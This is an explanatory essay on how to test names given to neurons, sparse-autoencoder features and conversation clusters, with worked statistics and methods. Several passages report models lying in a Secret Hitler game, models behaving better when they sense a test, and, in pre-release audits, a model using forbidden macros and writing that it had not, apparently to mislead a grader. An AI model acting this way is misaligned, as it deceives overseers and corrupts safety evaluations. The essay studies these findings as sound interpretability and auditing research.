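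A feature that seems to have two meanings sometimes has only one under a better description. A well-known neuron in an early image model responds to both cats and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a report by *MIT Technology Review*, Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars share. The same summary reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. The essay is presented as a working hypothesis, and the 90% figure is best read as a rough estimate.

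Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested a related claim more systematically on another Qwen model. They traced which earlier neurons activate a neuron and how later neurons use its output, then clustered these patterns into modes. Most neurons had either one mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. These modes describe a neuron's role in the computation, so a single mode can include texts on different topics. The researchers acknowledge that some neurons have several meanings, and that the count depends on what qualifies as a single concept. Using their descriptions, a judge could predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active, but the comparison was with random text, which rarely includes borderline cases.

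Another approach is to judge a neuron by what it adds to the model's output. Each neuron multiplies its activation by one fixed vector and adds the result to the model's running representation of the text. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) put these vectors into words using the J-lens, a technique for reading out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*). They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

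One example is a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds "John" both when the prompt is about the author of the fourth Gospel and when it is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool. Someone who looked only at the input would see two unrelated topics, even though the output is the same name in both cases. An existing automatic label, based on when the neuron is active, doesn't mention "John".

The 1% and the 90% aren't comparable, because one is a share of cases and the other a share of poles, and they use different definitions of a meaning. Together with the work of Tigges and colleagues, they make it less likely that most neurons are arbitrary mixtures. They don't show that a short label based on top examples will cover everything that activates a neuron. *NeuronScope* (2026) found that splitting a neuron's label into several meanings predicted its activations better than a label written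 in a single pass. Some of that gain may come from having more words, but the result suggests that one short description often leaves something out.

Even if every neuron had one job, many would need the same name, because short names could hardly distinguish so many neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model has to keep active on each token for its predictions to stay nearly as good. The number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to about 286,000 in the largest. The same group announced a test of the 90% claim but had not published it by late November 2026.

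### What if the feature disappears?

A model's neurons stay the same until someone changes the model, but its SAE features can change whenever someone trains a new SAE. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. They used the same text in the same order and changed only the random starting weights.

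For each feature in one SAE, the researchers checked how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a feature with a similar direction, meaning a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of them and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. About 52% of the features were stable and 10% were unstable. Longer training reduced the unstable share only to about 8%.

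Stable features had better labels, and were about 4.5 times as likely as unstable ones to have a perfect detection score. The two groups also had different kinds of labels. Among features with scores above 0.7, the word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of labels for unstable features and 11.3% of labels for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% of labels for unstable features and 32.0% for stable ones. A typical unstable feature was labeled "the substring 'Tro' at the start of words", while a typical stable one was labeled as the phrase "no longer" and similar expressions. GPT-5 could tell stable from unstable features with 88% accuracy from their labels alone.

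The label scores are rough, because each is based on only 14 passages. Two were random and most of the others were chosen for high activation, so a perfect score is weak evidence that a label rules out near misses. Language models may also be poor at judging spelling patterns, which would lower the scores of unstable features even if their labels were right. A good score did not guarantee stability either, since 1,020 of the unstable features scored above 0.7.

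Unstable features are not necessarily noise. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the individual directions changed between runs but together covered much the same region of the model's activation space. Similarly, one person can describe every position on a map by its distance north and east, and another by its distance northeast and northwest, but only the first uses "north" as an axis.

The researchers reproduced this effect with artificial data built from 100 known directions. Eighty were spread across 32 dimensions, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost every time. Features for the 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs and often failed to match any of the original directions. This shows that the explanation is possible, but not that it accounts for every unstable feature in GPT-2.

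If a feature disappears when someone retrains the SAE, its label may still correctly describe the texts that activated it. But the label can't support the claim that the model uses that feature as a separate unit, because the retrained SAE divided the same model's activity differently. A researcher who reports such a label should say which SAE it came from.

A feature's reappearance is evidence that it reflects something in the model, but doesn't prove that its label is right. Gerasimov and colleagues matched features by direction and labeled only one SAE's features, so they didn't test whether matched features would get the same name. A similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, so matched features could still differ in meaning.

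Measuring stability does reveal one failure that label scores miss. When the researchers trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, many labels still scored well, but the share of stable features fell sharply. Gerasimov and colleagues deliberately selected stable features by pooling the features of many SAEs and keeping the ones that reappeared most often. After brief training, the resulting dictionary reconstructed the model's activations about as well as an ordinary SAE, and its average label score was 0.850, compared with 0.818 for the ordinary SAE.

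## What happens when a conclusion rests on the names?

A wrong label in a dictionary of 16,000 features does little harm until someone draws a conclusion from it. The harm then depends on whether the conclusion would change if the label were corrected, and on whether anyone checks. Companies and researchers have used labels to describe how people use chatbots, argue about whether a model is honest, remove gender bias from a classifier, and judge whether a new model is safe.

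### Usage reports from Clio

Most people who read Clio's results can't check the names it gives groups of conversations, because Anthropic designed the system to keep conversations private. The model that summarizes each conversation leaves out personal details. Clio then drops groups with too few accounts or conversations, and another model removes any group whose description still contains private information. For public statistics, analysts see the names, descriptions and sizes of the remaining groups, arranged in a hierarchy.

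Tamkin and colleagues tested the system on invented conversations with known topics:

1. The researchers wrote 20 broad categories, such as "financial planning and investment".
2. Claude divided these into narrower topics, wrote requests about them in 15 languages and continued each conversation. This produced 19,476 conversations.
3. Clio summarized and grouped the conversations without being told the categories.
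4. Claude assigned each group to one of the 20 categories.

About 94% of the conversations ended up in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy was above 92% in every language. On a second set of 19,488 conversations about harmful or unethical topics, accuracy fell to 84%. Tamkin and colleagues attribute the drop partly to Claude's tendency to avoid engaging with such material, which also made the invented conversations worse, and partly to overlapping categories.

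The 94% comes from a task easier than naming, because Claude had a list of the correct categories in the last step. Even a vague name like "help with money" would have been enough to put a group under financial planning. When Clio had to invent the broad categories itself, the researchers judged the results only qualitatively. They found most of the results sensible, but Clio put many questions about geopolitics under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues".

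The invented conversations were also easier than real ones because each started from a single assigned topic. Claude models wrote, summarized and sorted them, so the test could miss any blind spot those models share.

Staff read 200 real conversations and compared them with their summaries. They judged the summaries accurate for 93% of the randomly chosen conversations and 98% of those that safety tools had flagged. Most errors came from long conversations with several requests, some of which the summary left out. Since 3% of conversations didn't clearly belong in their group, about 90% of ordinary conversations (0.93 × 0.97) were both summarized accurately and placed in a fitting group, if the two kinds of error are independent.

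That is good enough for claims about common uses but not about rare ones. Suppose Clio sorts 94% of conversations correctly and spreads its mistakes evenly over the other 19 categories. A category that actually holds 10% of conversations would appear to hold 9.7%, while one that holds 0.1% would appear to hold about 0.4%, and more than three-quarters of the conversations assigned to it would belong elsewhere.

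Comparisons between languages have another weakness. Tamkin and colleagues report that certain groups, such as one about aging populations and elder care, are unusually common in some languages. They also note that several groups may describe the same behavior but have different mixes of languages, so a claim about one group called "elder care" may not be true of all conversations about elder care.

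Anthropic also uses Clio to look for misuse and for gaps in its safety classifiers. In a group named for requests to write an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, the classifiers flagged only 60% of the conversations. If the name fits the whole group, the classifiers missed the other 40%, but some of those conversations may be harmless if the name fits only the typical members. Anthropic also had Claude's ratings of how concerning each conversation was, which Claude made without using the group's name. Claude's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.84 with staff ratings on 200 conversations.

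Authorized staff reviewed the suspicious groups before Anthropic banned accounts, and the company says it takes no automatic action based on Clio's groups alone. A misleading name that sounds alarming therefore wastes some staff time, but one that sounds innocent is more dangerous because staff may have no reason to open the group. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can't prove that a harmful pattern is absent.

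### Features named "deception"

If a feature represented deception, researchers could use it to detect lies, or suppress it to make a model more honest. Two studies from late 2025 tried versions of this on Llama 3.3 70B, using features from the company Goodfire. Both used a feature labeled "tactical deception and misdirection methods", but their results were very different.

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) had language models play a game based on the party game *Secret Hitler*. Each model received a made-up record of earlier rounds and learned that it was secretly the leader of the Fascists. The other players demanded to know its side. If it told the truth, it would probably lose. According to the rules, lying was banned but nobody enforced the ban. All 38 models lied at least once, although some played only a few games. Grok 3 lied least often, in two of ten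 games.

The researchers then examined features of a Gemma 2 model while it lied. Features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive in most of the lies. Only one of the expected features, labeled "secrecy in interactions", was reliably active. In Llama, they turned more than 100 deception-related features up or down, but none of the changes stopped the model from lying about its role. The method itself worked, since it stopped Llama from mentioning bananas when they used it on a feature labeled for bananas.

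One explanation is that "deception" can mean a topic or an act. A labeler who reads spy stories and fraud reports in a feature's top examples will reasonably name it "deception", but the sentence "I am a Liberal" isn't about deception, even when it is a lie. If this explanation is right, the features should be active on the game's rules, which mention deception several times, and inactive on the lie. DeLeeuw and colleagues suggest that strategic lying may instead depend on many parts of the model that no single feature captures.

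The lying in this game may also be unusual, because the prompt told the models to play "ruthlessly to win". A model that follows this instruction is playing a part, so a feature for real dishonesty might stay inactive. The researchers call their results preliminary, but anyone relying on these labels to detect lies would have missed most of the lies in the game.

DeLeeuw and colleagues had more success without labels in a second experiment, in which Llama could trade shares on inside information. Llama's overall pattern of feature activity differed clearly between answers that made the trade and answers that refused, which they see as a possible basis for assessing risk. But the features that differed most had labels such as "quantity fields in structured data" and "trade execution code patterns". Answers that place an order contain quantities and trading code that refusals lack, so the difference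 may reflect only what the answers contained, not how the model made an ethical decision.

Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, used such features to study what models say about consciousness. They first asked seven models to focus on their own focusing, then asked what the direct subjective experience was, if any. The models described an experience in 66% to 100% of trials. In the control conditions, six of the seven almost never did. The exception, Claude 4 Opus, described an experience in all control trials where the question came first, 82% of those that began with writing about Roman history, and 22% of those that began with ideas about consciousness.

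These answers could be role-play. To test this, Berg and colleagues gave Llama the same exercise, asked whether it was conscious and told it to answer honestly. Meanwhile, they set features with labels related to deception and role-play to strengths between −0.6 and +0.6. If Llama claims to be conscious only because it is playing a character, suppressing these features should make the claims rarer. Instead, Llama answered yes nearly every time when the features were suppressed and much less often when they were amplified.

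The result is surprising mainly because of the labels. Without them, it says that lowering certain features made Llama more likely to say it was conscious, and raising them made it less likely. Different names for the same features would suggest different conclusions:

| If the features represent | Suppressing them makes Llama | Its "yes" then suggests that |
|---|---|---|
| The act of deceiving | More honest | Its usual denial is insincere |
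| Playing a character | Drop a character, perhaps the usual assistant | The denial belongs to that character |
| Deception as a topic | Less likely to write about deception | Nothing clear about honesty |
| Something unknown | Different in some unknown way | The answer depends on these features |

Berg and colleagues tested the honesty reading with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. They report that Llama answered more truthfully with the features suppressed than with them amplified. This makes the last row less likely to be the full explanation, since the features affect more than talk about consciousness. But a model that repeats a popular myth isn't necessarily trying to deceive anyone. A feature that makes Llama write in the style of fiction or folklore could produce the same result.

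DeLeeuw and colleagues found evidence against the honesty reading. When they turned the feature labeled tactical deception all the way down, Llama still lied about its role. Suppressing a feature with that label doesn't reliably make Llama honest, so a "yes" under suppression may not be honest. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because they used different tasks and steering strengths, and features with the same label can differ.

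Berg and colleagues say that their findings are not direct evidence of consciousness. Their steering result is causal evidence about Llama's output, whatever the features are called, but the suggestion that Llama conceals its experience depends on the features' labels. A more direct test would be to prompt Llama to lie about simple facts, such as the color of an object in a story, and check whether the same features affect how often it lies.

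### Removing gender from a classifier

Sparse Feature Circuits, whose labels McCann analyzed, used people's judgments of features in a way that could easily have failed. It trained a simple classifier to tell professors from nurses using Pythia-70M's activations for short biographies. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could do well by recognizing gender alone.

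Their method, SHIFT, finds the features that affect the classifier most and has a person look at a display of each one, including texts on which it is active. The person decides whether the feature is relevant to the task. Of 67 features, the researchers judged 55 irrelevant to profession, many of them because they responded to gender, and removed these from the model's activations. They then tested the classifier on balanced data, with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses:

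| Classifier | Correct on profession | Matches gender | Correct in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Random features removed | 61.8% | 87.5% | 24.4% |
| Features judged irrelevant removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

On balanced data, the predictions of a classifier that ignores gender should match gender about half the time. Removing the features lowered the match rate from 87.4% to 54.0%, and retraining made the classifier nearly as good as one trained on balanced data.

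A description such as "female pronouns" can fit a feature's examples whether or not the feature matters to the classifier. SHIFT used the judgments to make a prediction about new data, and that prediction could have been wrong in two ways. If people had mistaken nursing features for gender features, removing them would have made the classifier worse at recognizing nurses. If they had overlooked important gender features, the classifier would still have relied on gender. The random removals show that removing features in general didn't cause the improvement.

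Retraining was an especially demanding test because the researchers reused the original biased data. The classifier could have relearned gender from any gender features that remained, but its predictions still matched gender close to 50% of the time.

SHIFT's success doesn't show that each of the 55 judgments was right. The researchers removed the features together, so a few mistakes could have gone unnoticed. People also had to decide only whether a feature was relevant to profession, which is easier than naming it exactly. The labels "she" and "women's first names" would have led to the same decision. And SHIFT had already selected features that affected the classifier, so nobody had to infer a feature's effect from its label.

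Dugan and colleagues built a detector of AI-written text that calculates its verdict from features' activations, not from their labels. It did well on texts from new sources, and one version had an F1 of 0.92 on a test set where an ordinary neural detector scored 0.75. If someone shuffled the labels among those features, the detector would be just as accurate, but a student accused of cheating would receive the same verdict with the wrong reasons. The detector's accuracy is therefore no evidence that its explanations are right.

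### Named directions in safety tests

AI companies now use similar evidence when they test new models for misaligned behavior, such as deceiving users. But a model may behave well because it recognizes that it is being tested. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic dealt with this problem in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had a misalignment rate of 0% on the company's existing tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction that they took to represent awareness of being evaluated, the rate rose to about 8%.

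If the direction represents evaluation awareness, the 8% is a better estimate than 0% of how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. If it represents something closer to caution, subtracting it could have caused the bad behavior. Two comparisons would help distinguish these explanations. Subtracting random directions of the same size would show whether any disturbance has this effect, and subtracting the named direction in ordinary conversations would show whether behavior worsens even when there is no test to recognize.

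Researchers can check names more directly when they know the answer. In a 2025 exercise, teams looked for a hidden objective that other researchers had deliberately trained into a model. *AI safety at the frontier*, a newsletter-style research summary, reports that a later comparison of eight techniques found SAE features and searches of the training data most effective. The people making the comparison already knew the objective, which makes a relevant label easier to recognize than in an audit of a new model, where nobody knows the answer.

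### Translating activations into text

Anthropic has also started to replace short labels with longer descriptions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in a few paragraphs, and another to reconstruct the activation from that description. If h is the activation, ĥ the reconstruction and h̄ the average activation, they measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

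FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

An FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. The trained systems reached 0.6 to 0.8. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains that researchers can't directly check whether a description is accurate, so they count it as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an outside test on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Both copies of the model usually start by learning from Claude's guesses about what a model would be thinking as it reads a text. The experimenters asked Claude for false guesses instead. The resulting system reached an FVE of 0.68, almost as high as the 0.70 of a normal one, although 99.3% of its claims about the text were implausible.

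A likely reason is that the descriptions still quoted the last word correctly. When the experimenters trained another system only on the final paragraph of Claude's guesses, which concerns the end of the text, it reached 0.67. Even in the normal system, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% as training improved the reconstruction.

Those figures come from a small model and a fifth of the usual training data, so they don't apply directly to Anthropic's systems. For Claude Opus 4.6, the text supported about 64% of claims about its theme, compared with 28% of claims about names and 24% of claims about other details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise reading the descriptions for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at several nearby words. They could measure these error rates only for claims about the text, because there is no similar record of what the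 model was thinking.

### What Anthropic checked

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the descriptions, along with other evidence, in the pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. The checks tested some parts of their conclusions much better than others.

In the best-supported case, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one example, a message mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian even before the word "vodka", and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. The researchers suspected faulty training data, and they found prompts that had been translated into English while their answers were left in the original language. Because they found the faulty data itself, readers can accept that the problem was real without trusting the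 descriptions.

In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 instead of the correct 491. Opus 4.6 used it and reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance, and they mentioned deception when it gave the answer. The researchers checked the first suggestion with an attribution graph, which estimates how features affect an answer. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active before the model called the calculator and had more influence on the answer than the calculator's result.

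The graph supports the account of the calculation, but it doesn't test whether "deception" is the right label. The researchers take the label to mean that the model registered a discrepancy, not that it planned to deceive, because the label appeared only at the answer. That interpretation is reasonable, but someone who saw only the label could easily have reported that the model planned to lie.

In a more serious case, Mythos Preview was told not to use macros, used one anyway, and added a line to its script stating that it had not. The script shows that this statement was false. The descriptions also attributed a motive to the model, that it was trying to mislead a grader. To test whether descriptions can capture such reasoning, the researchers studied a simpler case in Opus 4.6. A user asked for an odd number, but a hidden instruction revealed that even numbers earned a reward, and the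 model usually gave an even number. The researchers edited the description so that even numbers earned a penalty, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random direction.

This result shows that a description can capture something that affects behavior, since the edit changed "reward" to "penalty" without mentioning odd numbers. But it comes from a different model and a much simpler task, so it only indirectly supports the claim about Mythos Preview's motive.

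The most systematic check concerned evaluation awareness. For each conversation, the researchers took descriptions at 50 random words in the model's responses and counted the model as aware if a grader found a reference to being tested in any of them. The grader agreed with two researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions. But if it wrongly flagged 3% of descriptions, the chance of at least one false alarm in 50 would be 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or 78%. Results on real use are more reassuring, since only two of 50 ordinary coding conversations were flagged, and both were about designing evaluations.

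The researchers then varied how likely the model should be to suspect a test by comparing tests with real conversations, rewriting tests to look more realistic, and steering the model's evaluation awareness. The measure moved as expected each time, even when the model said almost nothing about being tested. This is good evidence that the descriptions track some difference between tests and ordinary use, but weaker evidence that the model believes it is being tested. A measure of how artificial the text looks would also fall as tests became more realistic.

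Researchers have a growing reason to want such tools. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading what a model writes may reveal less. Investigations of misbehavior also often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. Anthropic already uses translations of activations in some monitoring, but Lindsey's team judges that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a main defense. The audits support that judgment, because the findings that held up best were the ones researchers could confirm without the translations.

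## How can a name be tested before anyone relies on it?

Anthropic independently confirmed its conclusion when it found the faulty training data. Analysts who name clusters can rarely do that, but they can try to prove a name wrong before they use it. It makes sense to check first whether the cluster has a pattern, because no name will fit a cluster without one. If there is a pattern, the name may still fit no better than other names, hold only for typical members, or suggest a false cause.

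### Spotting the intruder

One test for patterns comes from research on topic models, which treat each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a list of words with probabilities. Researchers used to read a topic's most probable words and decide whether they made sense. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) instead tested whether people could find an "intruder" added to a topic's five most probable words. The intruder was improbable in that topic but common in another. Most people pick "apple" from dog, cat, horse, apple, pig and cow. With car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue and Zaire, no word stands out, so people can only guess, with a one-in-six chance of being right.

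The game has a right answer that the researchers know in advance, unlike the question of whether a group is "meaningful". A person who sees patterns everywhere gains no advantage, because an imagined theme doesn't help them find the intruder.

Chang and colleagues tested three kinds of topic model on newspaper and encyclopedia articles, with eight people judging each topic. People often found fewer intruders in topics from the models that predicted new text better. One possible reason is that the model with the lowest scores tends to produce related topics, so an intruder from a related topic may almost fit. A group that has a pattern can therefore score low because the intruder was too similar.

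The wrong answers can also be informative. One topic included the words "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight people chose "taxis" as the intruder, although it was one of the topic's own words. The topic scored badly, but anyone who read the answers could see that it was about politics and had one stray word.

Other versions test different parts of a grouping. Chang and colleagues also showed people the start of a document with four topics, three of which the model had assigned to it, and asked which didn't belong. *Unsupervised Topic Discovery in User Comments* (2021) adapted both tasks to clusters of tweets. *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (2026) asked ten philosophy students whether each set of words contained one topic or two, and focused on the pairs of topics that were easiest to confuse. If people see one topic in words drawn from two,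 the two groups may not deserve separate names.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, applied the intruder task to 56 SAE features from SmolLM2, a small language model. Each rater saw five short passages, four of which activated the feature about equally strongly. The fifth, the intruder, activated only other features. The researchers highlighted the active words in the four passages and random words in the intruder, so that raters couldn't identify it from the highlighting alone.

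The raters found the intruder 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They were right 78% of the time when the four passages came from the strongest tenth of the feature's activations. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%.

Paulo and Belrose did the rating themselves, so people who know less about SAEs might do worse. Their scores had a correlation of 0.87 across 40 features, but each score was based on only three to five trials. With four trials, the measured score for a feature whose true score is 65% will typically be off by about 24 points. Two raters who saw different trials would be unlikely to reach 0.87 with that much noise, so they probably saw the same trials. If so, the correlation partly reflects that some trials were easy for both raters.

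The intruder task doesn't test a label. Two people who looked at neuron 221's top questions on Quora could both find the intruder, one by looking for song meanings and the other by looking for nested quotation marks. Across the 56 features, human intruder scores correlated at only 0.50 with detection scores, which depend on a written label. Some features may have a pattern that people recognize but the label doesn't convey, although differences between the two tasks would also lower the correlation.

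For a single group, 20 trials with five options each are enough for a rough answer. Someone who guesses will get four right on average, and eight or more only about 3% of the time.

### Choosing between rival labels

Political scientists often use the topics found by topic models as measurements, for example to study which senators talk about health care. *Topics, Concepts, and Measurement* (Ying, Montgomery and Stewart, 2021) reviewed 20 articles that used topic models in three leading journals. More than half gave readers only lists of words as evidence of the topics' meaning. Such lists can be ambiguous. One topic's top words included "health", "care", "access" and "affordable", and readers could not easily tell whether it was about health care in general or reproductive rights. A finding that female legislators discuss the topic more would mean something different in each case.

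Ying and colleagues designed two tests for labels and tried them on Facebook posts by US senators. In the label intrusion test, workers read a post and four labels. Three labels belonged to the topics the model ranked as most prominent in the post, and workers had to find the fourth. In the optimal label test, only one of the four labels belonged to the post's main topic, and workers had to pick it.

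To find out whether the tests could tell good labels from bad ones, the researchers needed labels of known quality. They wrote careful labels themselves after reading each topic's main words and 50 of its posts. Research assistants wrote cursory labels from the words alone. For example, the careful label "Student Loan/Debt" corresponded to the cursory label "Economy". All the posts in the tests concerned domestic policy, but some of the wrong labels came from military and foreign topics:

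| Test | Wrong labels | Correct with careful labels | Correct with cursory labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label intrusion | Domestic | 70.3% | 49.0% |
| Label intrusion | Military or foreign | 92.8% | 93.9% |
| Optimal label | All domestic | 78.8% | 71.7% |
| Optimal label | All military or foreign | 96.4% | 91.8% |

Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The cursory labels did as well as the careful ones when the intruder came from a distant subject. The careful labels did clearly better only when the intruder was another domestic topic.

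Ying and colleagues ran each test twice with 500 tasks, and no pair of runs differed significantly. But they had selected topics on which their own labels agreed most, so labels for a typical topic might score lower. The careful labels also often joined two subjects, as in "Obamacare/Tax Policy". A label with two subjects fits more posts, so some of the careful labels' advantage may come from their breadth and not from the extra reading.

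*Keyword Assisted Topic Models* (2020) used a similar test. Workers saw a label and four sets of words, three of them from the labeled topic, and chose the set unrelated to the label. A weakness of this test is that workers could solve it without reading the label, by finding the set that differed from the other three. Workers also did the task without a label, and comparing the two versions on the same sets would show how much the label helped. Language models can do such tasks too. *Label Semantic Expansion via Label Guided Neural Topic Modeling* (2026) includes prompts for finding the item that doesn't belong and for matching a set of words to one of four labels.

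Running 500 tasks cost Ying and colleagues between $20 and $60. They warn against a universal pass mark, because technical documents are harder to judge than Facebook posts even when the labels are equally good. The scores are most useful for comparing labels on the same material, as with the careful and cursory labels. They also found that workers tended to favor labels more specific than the topic, which is a reason not to let a vote decide the name.

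### Rating more than the top examples

A label can beat its rivals on typical examples and still be wrong about the rest. Suppose a neuron in a vision model is active on all dogs, but slightly more so on poodles. Its 15 top images all show poodles. In a set of 50,000 images, three labels would compare as follows, if we ignore the slight preference for poodles:

| Label | Top images it fits | All images it fits | Correlation with the neuron |
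|---|---|---|---|
| "Poodle" | 15 of 15 | 500 | 0.30 |
| "Dog" | 15 of 15 | 5,000 | 1.00 |
| "Animal" | 15 of 15 | 20,000 | 0.41 |

People who rate only the images that activate the neuron most will give all three labels full marks. The correlation between the neuron's activation and whether a label fits can separate the labels because it covers every image.

Paulo and Belrose found direct evidence that the top examples of SAE features differ from weaker ones. They gave a language model five passages that activated the same feature, four from the strongest tenth of its activations and one from the weakest tenth. The model picked out the weak passage 51% of the time. If strong and weak activations had the same meaning, it would have done so about 20% of the time.

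Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Top Activations*, estimated the correlation from ratings by crowd workers. Having people check one label against 50,000 images costs about $600, so checking labels for a few thousand neurons could cost about a million dollars. A small random sample costs much less but contains few images of anything rare. If 1% of the images show an alpine ibex, a random sample of 180 will include about two of them.

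Their solution is importance sampling, which means choosing informative images more often than random sampling would and then giving each one less weight. Suppose 90 of the 180 images in the sample show an ibex. That share is 50 times the normal 1%, so each ibex image counts as 1/50 of an image. The other images make up 50% of the sample instead of 99%, so each counts as 1.98. After weighting, the ibex images again make up 1% of the total, but the estimate draws on 90 of them instead of about two.

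Nobody knows which images show an ibex before people have rated them, so Oikarinen and colleagues had SigLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches a picture, make a first guess. Each image's chance of selection is

q = 0.8 × q_guided + 0.2 × p

Here p is an image's chance of selection under random sampling, and q is its chance under this method. The guided part of q, q_guided, is higher for images likely to affect the correlation most, based on SigLIP and the neuron's activation. Each image is weighted by p/q. Because q is at least 0.2p, no weight can exceed five, and images wrongly rated as unimportant using SigLIP can still be selected. The method needed about one-thirteenth as many images as random sampling for the same accuracy.

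### Combining raters who make mistakes

Crowd workers also make errors, giving the wrong answer about 23% of the time by Oikarinen and colleagues' estimate. These errors matter most for rare concepts. If 100 of 10,000 images show an ibex, a rater would recognize it in 77 of them but would also report an ibex in 2,277 of the other 9,900. Only about 3% of the images marked "yes" would show an ibex.

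Several ratings help, and Bayes' rule shows by how much. If each rater errs independently at rate η, then

odds after the ratings = odds before × ((1 − η)/η)^(yes − no)

where "yes" and "no" are the numbers of raters who gave each answer. For a concept present in 1% of images, the odds before any ratings are 1 to 99. The probability that it is present is then:

| Answers | Raters wrong 23% of the time | Raters wrong 10% of the time |
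|---|---|---|
| One yes | 3% | 8% |
| Two yes | 10% | 45% |
| Three yes | 27% | 88% |
| Two yes, one no | 3% | 8% |

If two of three crowd workers say an image shows an ibex, the chance that it does is only 3% given the workers' error rate, but a majority vote would count it as an ibex. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore calculate the correlation from the probability instead of the majority vote. Their method needed about a third as many ratings per image as simpler ways of combining answers.

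The result also depends on the odds before the ratings, which the researchers can take from SigLIP. If SigLIP puts the chance of an ibex at 50%, three yeses raise it to 97%. This saves money, but the final answer then depends partly on the model. Shared errors are a problem here too, because if a chamois looks like an ibex to most people, three yeses are only slightly stronger evidence than one.

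Using both methods, Oikarinen and colleagues paid for three ratings of each of 180 images per label. This cost $2.16 per label, or $2,160 for all 1,000 labels, which five labeling methods produced for 100 neurons in each of two vision models. They estimate that reaching the same accuracy with random sampling and majority votes would have cost about $90,000.

Linear Explanations, the best of the five methods, produced labels with an average correlation of only about 0.2 with the neurons' activations. It was the only method designed to describe the whole range of a neuron's activity. Newer methods based on language models did no better than simpler ones, partly because they focused on the images that activated each neuron most and wrote labels that were too specific.

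The low correlations are more convincing than the size of Linear Explanations' lead. The method used SigLIP to write its labels, and SigLIP also influenced the scores, so much of the lead may come from this overlap. On one of the two models, its labels scored 0.245 and the runner-up's scored 0.157. Using only the human ratings, without SigLIP's estimates, the scores were 0.102 and 0.093, a difference that could easily be chance. Linear Explanations still came first on both models.

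Another option is to use better raters instead of collecting more ratings. On the images used to validate the method, kappa was about 0.40 among crowd workers and 0.77 among three members of the research team. Experts cost more per hour, but the table above suggests that three answers from people who are wrong 10% of the time are far more useful than three from people who are wrong 23% of the time.

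### Testing one cluster, step by step

An analyst could combine these tests on the flattery cluster from earlier. An algorithm has put 200 of 10,000 conversations in one group, and a company wants to know whether it can report that the group contains the cases in which its assistant flatters users. The time estimates below assume one minute per conversation, about as long as Schroeder and colleagues' unassisted workers spent on each excerpt.

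First, three people each read a different random sample of 20 conversations from the group. Each person then writes a name for the group before seeing what the others wrote or what a language model suggested.

The same people also name five decoys, each made up of 200 random conversations, without knowing which groups are real. They may answer "no pattern." In the BERT experiment, annotators saw patterns in about a third of random sets. At that rate, if the three people judge independently, all three will name a given decoy about 4% of the time. Their names should rarely match, because they read different conversations. The exception is a theme that is common everywhere, such as help with computer code. If the names for the real group match no better than those for the decoys, the analyst should drop the name.

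If the company also wants to claim that flattery forms a natural group, random conversations are too easy a comparison. Each decoy should instead be a conversation and its 199 nearest neighbors, because any such set probably has something in common.

Next, the analyst turns the name into a membership rule, such as "The assistant praises the user or the user's work more than the conversation justifies. Thanks, greetings and deserved praise don't count." Two people separately apply the rule to 50 conversations, half from the group and half from nearby groups. This mix helps avoid the kappa paradox. If the two still disagree often after one revision of the rule, readers of the company's report won't know what the company is counting either.

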